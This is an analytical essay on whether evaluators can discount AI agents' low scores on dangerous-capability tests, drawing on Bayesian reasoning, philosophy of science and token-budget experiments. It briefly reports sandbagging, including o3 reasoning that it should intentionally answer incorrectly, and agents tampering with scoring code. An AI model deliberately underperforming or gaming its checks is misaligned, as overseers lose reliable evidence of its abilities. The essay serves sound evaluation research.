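# The unfalsifiability objection to discounting AI agents' low capability scores

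## What a low agentic score is and why evaluators discount it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching an amateur through making a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. It is fairly easy to interpret a model's success on these tests. Failure should be reassuring, but evaluators often don't take it at face value, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, better prompts or a larger budget. Critics think this habit makes it impossible for any result to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

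### From a threat to a decision

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual process. Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and which part of the work an AI model could do for them. From this they derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would help such a person significantly more than existing tools do and the developer must add safeguards. Thresholds tend to be abstract. One of DeepMind's examples is a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon and so "meaningfully" increase the harm they could do. Someone has to define "meaningfully" before anyone can write a test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends doing this while designing the evaluation, so that nobody argues about the threshold after seeing the results.

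Evaluators can't ethically test whether an amateur with an AI model can really build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks that they believe correlate with dangerous abilities, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen or an attack on a simulated network. In a process called elicitation, they also try to get the best performance they can out of the model through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on relevant examples) or more computation at run time. DeepMind aims for roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes in its paper that some further improvement is always possible, so elicitation has "no clear boundary".

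If the model scores well below the threshold, its developer can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the skill needed to cause the harm. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument and needs safeguards. For its Astra model, for example, OpenAI strengthened the training that makes the model refuse disallowed hacking requests. In a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts that it judged to be higher risk. Such measures cost money and can block legitimate work, so a developer has reason to care whether a model reaches the threshold.

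A score too low to show the dangerous capability is a null result, and strong models still produce them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a suite built on real software and hardware. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models solved it in every completed run.

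Discounting a null result means giving it less weight as evidence of incapability because elicitation may have fallen short. Evaluators do this openly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI added that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, since the model had got stuck in ordinary computer systems elsewhere in the simulation. The Decoder reported that a newer Mythos Preview later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI points out that there are two versions of Mythos Preview, one much stronger than the other. The later success therefore doesn't vindicate AISI's caution, because it can't show what the version that failed would have done with more help.

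### What happens in an agentic run

In a knowledge evaluation, a model answers questions, usually with a single reply to each, and a grader compares the replies with a key. In an agentic evaluation, the model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It cannot operate these tools by itself, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies the tools, memory and a loop that runs the model repeatedly.

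AISI described one such loop in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). The institute ran nine models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, hacking exercises where the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each task ten times. In each attempt, the scaffold sent the model a message about its role and tools, and then the task. The model wrote a reply, which could include a tool call such as a shell command. The scaffold executed the command in an isolated Linux machine, added the output to the conversation and sent the full conversation back to the model for its next reply. If a reply contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a line urging the model to carry on.

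The loop stopped when the agent submitted the right flag, when the conversation grew longer than the model could take in, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most attempts took 100 to 800 messages, and the evaluators scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Whether an agent passes or fails a task depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools and the budget together. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really about "a testing configuration".

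### Why a capable agent can fail

An agent can have the skill that a task requires and fail anyway. People who read transcripts, the full logs of a run, keep finding the same sorts of cause:

- A tool is broken or missing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, report that tool-use errors account for upwards of half of the failed tasks in many agentic evaluations. That figure may well include clumsy use of tools that worked.
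- The instructions arrive damaged or contradict each other. A bug in the scaffold can cut off the end of the task prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which the scaffold's instructions about how to abstain clashed with the benchmark's, and models sometimes handed in their reason for abstaining as though it were the answer.
- The token budget runs out. Mythos Preview was still making more progress with more tokens when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million on the network simulations.
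- The model refuses. In AISI's 2025 study, one model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It sent variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" over and over, mostly through the tool for submitting flags. For this reason evaluators often test versions without safeguards, as AISI did with the two Astra models.
- The model gives up early. Three other models in the 2025 study worked for a while, then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, and stopped calling tools.
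- The task itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of a customer-service benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, and found errors in 25, among them wrong database entries and answer keys that broke the airline's own stated policy. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The score counts a task only if the agent succeeds all five times.)
- The model underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Researchers have already fine-tuned models to imitate the abilities of a weaker one.

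Evaluators call a failure spurious if slightly more elicitation would remove it, but none of this means that most failures are spurious. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) audited 6,028 agent runs to see where leading models fail on hard tasks. The most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests, whichever scaffold the models used. Models also sometimes gave up, notably GPT-5.4, but most failures looked like a lack of ability. AISI similarly cautioned that the data from its own study could not show whether the models would have solved more tasks if the refusals and tool problems had been fixed.

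### Why many steps matter

Suppose an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each step right is *p*, regardless of what happened on the others. Its chance of completing the task is then *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. A repair that raises the reliability of each step by four points, to 99%, raises the agent's score by about 46 points, to 82%.

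A 20-question quiz behaves quite differently, because each question earns its own mark.

| Chance of getting each step or question right | Average score on a 20-question quiz | Chance of completing a 20-step task | Chance of failing that task ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | 27% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | practically 0% |

The right-hand column is the important one for null results. An agent that gets four out of five steps right will most likely fail ten times in a row, and it then gets the same pass-or-fail score as an agent that can do nothing.

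Scaffolds can make this sort of difference. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* contrasts Terminus-2, a scaffold that takes the agent straight from planning through execution to completion, with Claude Code and Codex, which let the agent check and correct its work. Suppose the 95% agent notices every mistake and gets one retry at each failed step, with the same odds. It now fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 95% with the same model. This is the best case, because real agents don't notice every mistake.

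The formula is also too simple because steps differ in difficulty, and one impassable step brings the score to zero however good the agent is at the rest. This is roughly what happened to Mythos Preview in Cooling Tower. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving partial credit. In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, but its pass rate would have been zero because it never reached the end.

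### Why a failure proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure sets no upper bound. This is partly a matter of logic. One example is enough to prove that a model can do X, because the claim requires only that some combination of prompt, tools, training and budget gets the model to do it. Proving that the model cannot do X would mean ruling out every combination, including those nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart add that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation could still be improved, and they cite a case in which a new scaffold raised the same model's score many times over.

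Successes need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers online or tampered with the scoring code. But a reader can check the log for cheating, and once they have ruled it out, the success is valid.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and derives a version of this limit that better elicitation cannot remove. The argument concerns an agent's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for any skill. An agent that draws fine distinctions can always act as if it drew only coarse ones, but the reverse is impossible because an agent must respond identically to inputs it cannot tell apart. A model can therefore hide an ability but not fake one it lacks, and no test of behaviour alone can expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model.

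That result applies to quizzes as well as agents, but the asymmetry is usually wider for agentic tests. They have more parts that can break and more settings that someone might have chosen better, and a small fault multiplies across steps into a large loss. The faults are also harder to find. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that some evaluations use 100 million to a billion tokens per task, far more than people can read.

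Knowledge tests can also understate a model's capability. A model may refuse every question about pathogens, give a correct answer in units the grader does not accept, or answer wrongly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model predicted a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". A fault of that kind can ruin the score on a whole quiz. But agentic tests are more vulnerable to isolated faults, because a fault in one step can make the entire task fail, whereas a fault in one quiz question loses only one mark out of twenty.

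Critics object that if evaluators can blame any failure on too little elicitation, no result could show that a model is safe. Whoever sets the rules could then restrict any model at will, however badly it scored.

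## The objection stated precisely and tested

The complaint that evaluators can explain away any failure contains three claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

- The logical claim is that no finite search can prove a capability absent, because someone might still find a set-up that works.
- The evidential claim is that a null result therefore carries no weight, so a model that has failed a test is just as likely to be dangerous as it was before.
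- The institutional claim is that whoever judges the elicitation can reject any result, and can therefore restrict any model.

No single author seems to have made all three claims, so the objection is a composite. Evaluators such as Barnett and Thiergart make the logical claim about their own work. The worry about restrictions that no evidence can lift comes from computer security, where Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, raised it about passwords and other defences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by a different Barnett with Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), also complains of unfalsifiability, but in the prediction that AI systems will turn on humanity, not in the interpretation of test scores.

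### Proof and evidence

The logical claim is true, since nobody can try every possible way of eliciting a capability. Physics has the same difficulty. Newton's theory predicts a planet's path only if nothing else is disturbing it. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, points out that no observation can rule out every other cause anywhere in the universe.

Evaluators can establish more about a single set-up. If a model fails 300 out of 300 independent attempts with the same prompt, tools and budget, they can rule out a success rate above 1% for that set-up at 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). They still don't know how often it would succeed with a better scaffold.

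But evidence can fall well short of proof and still count. If a coastguard crew has searched most of a bay for a missing boat, it hasn't proved that the boat isn't there, but whoever plans the next day's search should take the first one into account.

### What a failure does to the odds

How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate, *d*, which is the probability that the test would have shown the capability if the model had it. Suppose that before the test an evaluator puts the probability that the model is capable at 30%. Suppose also that an incapable model always fails, which is roughly right if someone checks the successes for cheating. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the model is capable despite having failed:

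P(capable, given a null result) = 0.3(1 − *d*) / (0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are capable. If a test has *d* = 0.9, 270 of them pass. The other 30 fail along with the 700 incapable models, so 30 of the 730 failing models, or 4.1%, are capable. If *d* = 0.2, only 60 pass, which leaves 240 capable models among the 940 that fail, or 25.5%. If *d* = 0, all 1,000 models fail, and the probability that a failing model is capable stays at 30%.

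People will disagree about the starting figure. The table shows what happens with others.

| Probability of capability before the test | After a null result with *d* = 0.2 | After a null result with *d* = 0.5 | After a null result with *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 42.9% | 13.0% |

A null result multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1 − *d*, whatever those odds were before the test. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about *d* must therefore lower their odds by the same factor, though they will still disagree afterwards.

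So an evaluator who discounts a null result entirely is making the very strong claim that *d* = 0. That would mean a capable model had no chance of passing, so there was no point in running the test. Anyone who thought the model might pass, and would have been alarmed if it had, must be somewhat reassured when it fails.

This follows from the arithmetic. With *d* = 0.5 and a starting probability of 30%, there is a 15% chance of a success, which raises the probability of capability to 100%, and an 85% chance of a failure, which lowers it to 17.6%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 30%. If a failure left the probability at 30%, the average would be 40.5%. The evaluator would then expect the test to leave them more worried on average, and so would have reason to be more worried before running it.

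The evidential claim is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is true because *d* can be very low. In the 20-step task, if an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time counts as capable, ten failures in a row lower the probability of capability only from 30% to 27.6%. If only agents with 95% reliability per step count, the same ten failures lower it to about 0.5%. To lower the probability from 30% to below 5%, a test needs a detection rate of about 88%, or about 98% to lower it below 1%. Many agentic tests may well fall short of these rates. Evaluators can estimate *d*, for instance by running a model known to have the skill through the same test.

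### Why ten failures may count as little more than one

A developer might hope to compensate for a low detection rate by running the test many times, but this works only if the runs can fail independently.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scaffold has a hidden fault, such as a bug that cuts off the end of the prompt, which makes even a capable model fail every time. Without the fault, a capable model passes half of its attempts. Its overall chance of failing any one attempt is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Someone who treats ten failures as independent will raise 0.6 to the tenth power, get 0.6%, and conclude that the probability that the model is capable has dropped from 30% to about 0.3%.

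That is wrong by a factor of about 30. A fault would affect all ten runs, so a capable model fails all ten slightly more than 20% of the time. The ten failures therefore lower the probability that the model is capable only to 7.9%, and a million more failures on the same scaffold wouldn't lower it noticeably further. Ten more failures from a second team, with its own scaffold and a separate 20% chance of a fault, could lower it to 1.7%. They would lower it less if both teams share a blind spot, or if the model refuses the task in both scaffolds.

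### Guarantees and predictions

Evaluators have debated this on an online forum. One group accepted that tests couldn't yet put an upper bound on what a model can do, but thought that more money, people and time would produce tests good enough for the decisions that now depend on them. One reader asked why they were so sure such tests were possible even in principle, and suspected wishful thinking. Another thought it hopeless to try to show that a model lacks a capability under any elicitation technique that might be invented later, since this would take something like a complete science of AI.

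One of the evaluators replied by separating strict guarantees from probabilistic predictions. A strict guarantee would be something like a mathematical proof that no future technique will bring the capability out, and the evaluator didn't expect anyone to provide one. A probabilistic prediction gives a range for, say, what a determined actor could get out of the model within four years by spending $1 million on improving it. If the 95% upper bound crosses a level agreed beforehand, the developer treats the model differently.

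It seems right to accept the logical claim and reject the evidential one, as this reply does. The reply also yields forecasts that can be tested. If capabilities exceed their 95% upper bounds much more often than one time in twenty, the forecasters' method is bad. Unfortunately, finding that out takes many models, and a regulator may have to decide about a single model.

Another participant pointed out that nobody yet knows whether such forecasts are possible. They are possible if new elicitation methods bring modest, fairly regular gains, but mostly not if a new method occasionally makes a model ten times better. The first sceptic eventually agreed that the research deserved more money, partly because if it failed, people would stop pretending they had the problem under control.

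### When it is fair to blame the test

A critic can accept all the arithmetic and object that an evaluator can still insist, after each failure, that *d* must have been tiny. Philosophers of science know this well as the problem of when a scientist may blame the apparatus and keep the theory.

Karl Popper traced his answer to a 1919 conversation with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child who didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Popper (1957), in *Science*, concludes that a theory able to explain every conceivable observation gets no support from any of them. An evaluator who attributes every success to capability and every failure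 to poor elicitation is doing what Adler did, especially if they then add the failure to their list of cases where elicitation fell short.

Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. He thought an irrefutable theory could still be true and important, but that evidence couldn't support it. So a critic who shows that the claim "the elicitation was insufficient" is unfalsifiable hasn't shown that the elicitation was sufficient, let alone that the model is safe.

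Popper also knew that people can rescue any theory. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists some of the ways: add an assumption, change a definition, or doubt the experimenter or the cleverness of the theorist. Evaluators can use all of these. They can suppose a hidden fault, change what "capable" means after seeing the score, or say that the testers weren't good enough at prompting.

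Popper would allow an extra assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. "The agent failed because its shell commands timed out after 30 seconds" meets this standard, because someone can raise the limit and rerun the test, and if the agent still fails, the explanation is refuted. "The elicitation was insufficient" doesn't meet it on its own. Popper also thought scientists could ignore a bare appeal to derivations that someone might discover in future, and "somebody may build a better scaffold" sounds much like that. But the appeal is no longer bare if the evaluator can cite how often people have found better scaffolds for similar models and how much they helped.

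The French physicist Pierre Duhem had explained why the excuse is always available. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists also need assumptions about the instruments and the conditions to derive a prediction. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. The prediction that a capable agent will pass a hacking test also assumes that the scaffold works, the budget is large enough, the model isn't refusing and the task has a solution. When the agent fails, at least one of these assumptions is probably false, or the agent isn't capable, and the score alone doesn't show which.

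Sometimes the apparatus is at fault. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discusses the chemist William Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements put chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. A defender of Prout could say that the chlorine wasn't pure and that chemists needed better methods of purification. This was more or less correct, though it must have sounded like a feeble excuse. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, which the chemical methods of the time couldn't separate.

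Even if Duhem's point holds, evaluators can calculate how much failures should change their confidence in both the scaffold and the model. In the example of the scaffold with a 20% chance of a fault, ten failures raise the probability of a fault to 26% and cut the probability that the model is capable from 30% to 7.9%.

Popper's rule doesn't exclude a long series of excuses if each one is testable. In a story Lakatos tells, a physicist finds a planet off its predicted course and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never gives up Newton's theory. An evaluator could do the same, blaming the scaffold, then the token budget, then the lack of fine-tuning,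 while the model fails at every stage.

Lakatos's answer was to judge the whole series. His radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) called a research programme progressive if scientists keep using it to predict new facts, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return 72 years ahead. In a degenerating programme, they only make up explanations for known facts. By this standard, evaluators who blame elicitation are doing respectable science if they say which repair should raise the score, and it does. Their programme is degenerating if repair after repair makes no difference and they always offer a new explanation.

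This is the most useful of the three philosophers' tests, but it has no deadline. Lakatos said that a programme may need decades to make progress, and that sticking with a degenerating one isn't dishonest so long as the record stays public. That is workable in physics, but not for a company that wants to release a model next month or a regulator who wants to block the release.

### How to tell whether a test works

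Harry Collins, a British sociologist, found a further difficulty when he studied the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To judge those detectors, physicists needed to know whether they would pick up gravitational waves, but they needed a good detector to find out whether there were any waves strong enough to pick up. Collins called this the experimenter's regress.

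The explanation that "the elicitation was insufficient" can be circular in the same way. Good elicitation brings out the abilities a model has, but evaluators learn which abilities it has through good elicitation. If they judge the elicitation by the score, they will take any low score as proof that the elicitation was bad, and the objection to their reasoning is correct.

Collins contrasted the wave detectors with a type of laser that other laboratories had trouble copying. Nobody argued for long about whether a copy worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. A hacking agent's success is similarly easy to recognise, because the agent has got into the network. The regress is a problem only for people interpreting failures, who need a check on the test that doesn't depend on the model in dispute.

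Such checks also rest on assumptions. Physicists calibrated the wave detectors with artificial pulses of energy, and Collins objected that this assumed real waves would act on the detectors in much the same way. Likewise, a positive control (a model known to have the capability) can show that a test finds the capability in that model, but evaluators must still assume that the new model doesn't need very different elicitation. That assumption is narrower than "our elicitation was good enough", though, and they can test it by using several different controls.

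### The parallel in computer security

Herley's argument comes closest to the objection against AI evaluators. A break-in shows that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. From this Herley proves that no observation can refute the claim that some defence is necessary. Refuting "you need a long password to be secure", for example, would require showing that an account with a short password is secure, which nobody can do. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim.

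A new attack, or just the thought of one, can therefore justify adding a defence, but no experience can justify dropping one, so defences pile up. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

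The claim "This model needs restrictions because somebody may yet elicit the capability" has the same form, and uneventful use under the restrictions won't refute it either. Herley remarks that passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks.

Herley also identifies wording that makes a claim impossible to test. If a defence is necessary "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", nobody can show that any particular attacker was motivated enough. Google DeepMind's aim of roughly matching the effort of a motivated bad actor has the same weakness until someone specifies how much effort that is.

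Stating the conditions under which the claim would fail answers the objection. "Five skilled people with $1 million and three months cannot get this model to break into this network" is a claim that five such people could refute. Claims that a defence is sufficient are already falsifiable, since one successful attack disproves them. The same is true when a developer says that its elicitation was sufficient for a stated adversary. But an evaluator who says that it was insufficient, without naming an adversary or level of effort, has made a claim that cannot be shown to be wrong.

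The parallel has limits. Herley's proof concerns outright refutation, but a null result can lower a claim's probability without refuting it. Herley recommends using probabilities once analysts assume realistic limits on what attackers can do, know and afford. Evaluators also have an advantage over people defending a bank account, because they can stage the attack themselves and repeat it instead of waiting for a criminal.

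This advantage is smaller for a model whose weights (its learned parameters) anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can retest it when a new technique appears, and can add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so an assessment of it has to account for elicitation techniques that people may invent years later. Herley's proof depends on the same kind of open-ended future, so a null result from today's techniques deserves less weight.

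### Who decides, and the charge in reverse

The institutional claim is about power, so it depends on the rules, and Bayes's theorem can't settle it. An official who sees a low score before deciding how much elicitation was enough can indeed reject any result. The official has much less discretion if the rules fix the required effort in advance or let the developer appeal to someone else. A roughly similar dispute arose over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

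*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that both regulations and company commitments already tie major deployment decisions to risk assessments. The person judging the elicitation may be an official looking for reasons to restrict, but developers also judge the elicitation of their own models, and they have a commercial reason to find it adequate.

The philosopher Otto Neurath suggested that scientists could resolve a conflict between theory and observation by dropping the report of the observation. As Lakatos recounts, Popper answered that science then needs rules "to limit the arbitrariness of 'deleting' (or else 'accepting')" such reports. The rules have to cover accepting as well as deleting, because arbitrary acceptance does as much damage as arbitrary rejection.

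A developer that accepts every null result, however weak the test, can give the agent a broken scaffold and a tiny budget, watch it fail, and announce that the model lacks the capability. If *d* is 0.05, that failure should lower a 30% probability that the model has the capability only to 28.9%. Treating the model as certainly incapable assumes that *d* = 1, which is as extreme as assuming that *d* = 0. The developer can also be subtler, improving the elicitation only while that is easy and stopping while the score is still low enough not to cause concern.

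A claim of safety made in this way is as immune to the developer's own testing as the critics say a claim of danger is. By Popper's condition for supporting evidence, a test result supports the safety claim only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it. Events can eventually refute the claim that a model can't help anyone break into a hospital's network, because someone may use the model to do it, but no number of uneventful years can refute the claim that better elicitation might bring out a dangerous skill. This difference gives critics some grounds for singling out the claim of danger, but it is a poor reason to relax about the claim of safety, since the refutation would be an attack on a hospital.

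## What happened when more effort was applied after a low score

An evaluator who blames a low score on poor elicitation is predicting that more effort on the same model will raise the score. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving models more tokens, a different scaffold or a repaired test. Some scores nearly doubled, while others didn't change.

### The same model or a newer one

An elicitation gain is a rise in score that comes from getting more out of the same model, so it shows that the earlier score was too low. A new-model gain comes from testing a different model, so it isn't evidence of whether the earlier score was right. For example, AISI found that, with the same budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could have completed 22. Similarly,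 the Astra models' success at Zero Energy doesn't show that AISI got too little out of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The distinction is less clear when a developer trains a model further and keeps the name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) notes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what it can do, as happened with Mythos Preview. When judging an old null result, it seems best to treat the retrained version as a new model, unless the people who might misuse the model could do the training themselves. Anyone can fine-tune a model they have downloaded, but when a company keeps the weights private, its customers can fine-tune the model only as far as the company allows.

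### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, tried to measure elicitation gains. It wanted to know how much safety margin evaluators should leave for improvements someone might make after a test.

METR began with the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and two later versions that OpenAI had released in 2023. It ran all three in a simple scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. It then took the newest version and improved the scaffold in stages:

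- It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images.
- It had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings.

The 195 tasks included programming puzzles, broken servers, two very easy hacking challenges and difficult science questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

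OpenAI's training raised the success rate from 5% to 30% (26 points before rounding), about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's improvements raised the rate from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about six points, so the true gain could have been zero or perhaps twice as large. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so changing the scaffold can easily lower the score.

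Raw GPT-4's score of 5% was a very poor guide to how well it could work as an agent after OpenAI's training, but METR found it hard to add much after that. METR listed reasons to distrust both results. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it had kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at some of them, which could exaggerate differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it didn't try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

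Later in 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. The model did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities, because a few days of work on the scaffold had improved the results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR also reported that its testing of o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too limited to establish robust bounds.

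One of METR's evaluators later warned against reading too much into the failures that METR called spurious, because small changes to the scaffold wouldn't fix many of them. With earlier models, a little effort had fixed about half of the spurious failures. Treating every such failure as fixable will therefore overstate the elicitation gap, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

### Larger token budgets

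The best evidence for discounting low scores comes from hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rates kept rising when AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. The rise was larger for newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a criminal could easily afford token budgets that many evaluators had not been testing.

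GPT-5.5 is a particularly clear case. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI then measured how token budgets affect a model's time horizon, meaning here the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's hacking suite took 12 hours as of May, but an error in that figure is very unlikely to account for the whole gain.

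Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long humans take on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and AISI expects week-long tasks to take billions. If an agent runs out of tokens halfway through a long task, the test had almost no chance of detecting the ability, so the failure should not change anyone's view of whether the agent has it. The relationship is loose, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens.

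*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates this effect from the gains that come from spending more on a task than it strictly needs. Redwood expects those gains to be real but expensive in many areas, and gives the example of an eightfold increase in computation that only doubles the time horizon. AISI's hacking results also show diminishing returns, since each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. The budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so if the pattern held, achieving the same gain again would take a billion tokens. At AISI's prices, that might cost up to $1,200 per attempt, which a well-funded attacker could still afford.

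Outside hacking, the results are much more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than usual on five tests. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the conversation grew too long and let them submit an answer up to 999 times.

| Test | Largest usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
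|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, with tools) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions, no tools) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

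The two large gains varied greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two tests by about 25%. A low score may therefore deserve heavy discounting at 1 million tokens but not at 10 million. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times as large.

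More tokens also did little for a weak model on a hard task. In The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it reached its token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it probably lacked the ability to go further. The token budget didn't cause that failure, though a better scaffold might still have helped.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, found no benefit from two kinds of extra effort. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort lowered its average score by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Combining three runs changed the score by at most half a point, at three times the cost. But the higher reasoning setting used only 12% more tokens, so it was a fairly weak test of whether more reasoning helps.

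### Different scaffolds

Researchers have tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, on two sets of tasks, with opposite results.

On CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%, so a claim that the 42% was under-elicited would have been correct. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's team checked and accepted the higher score.

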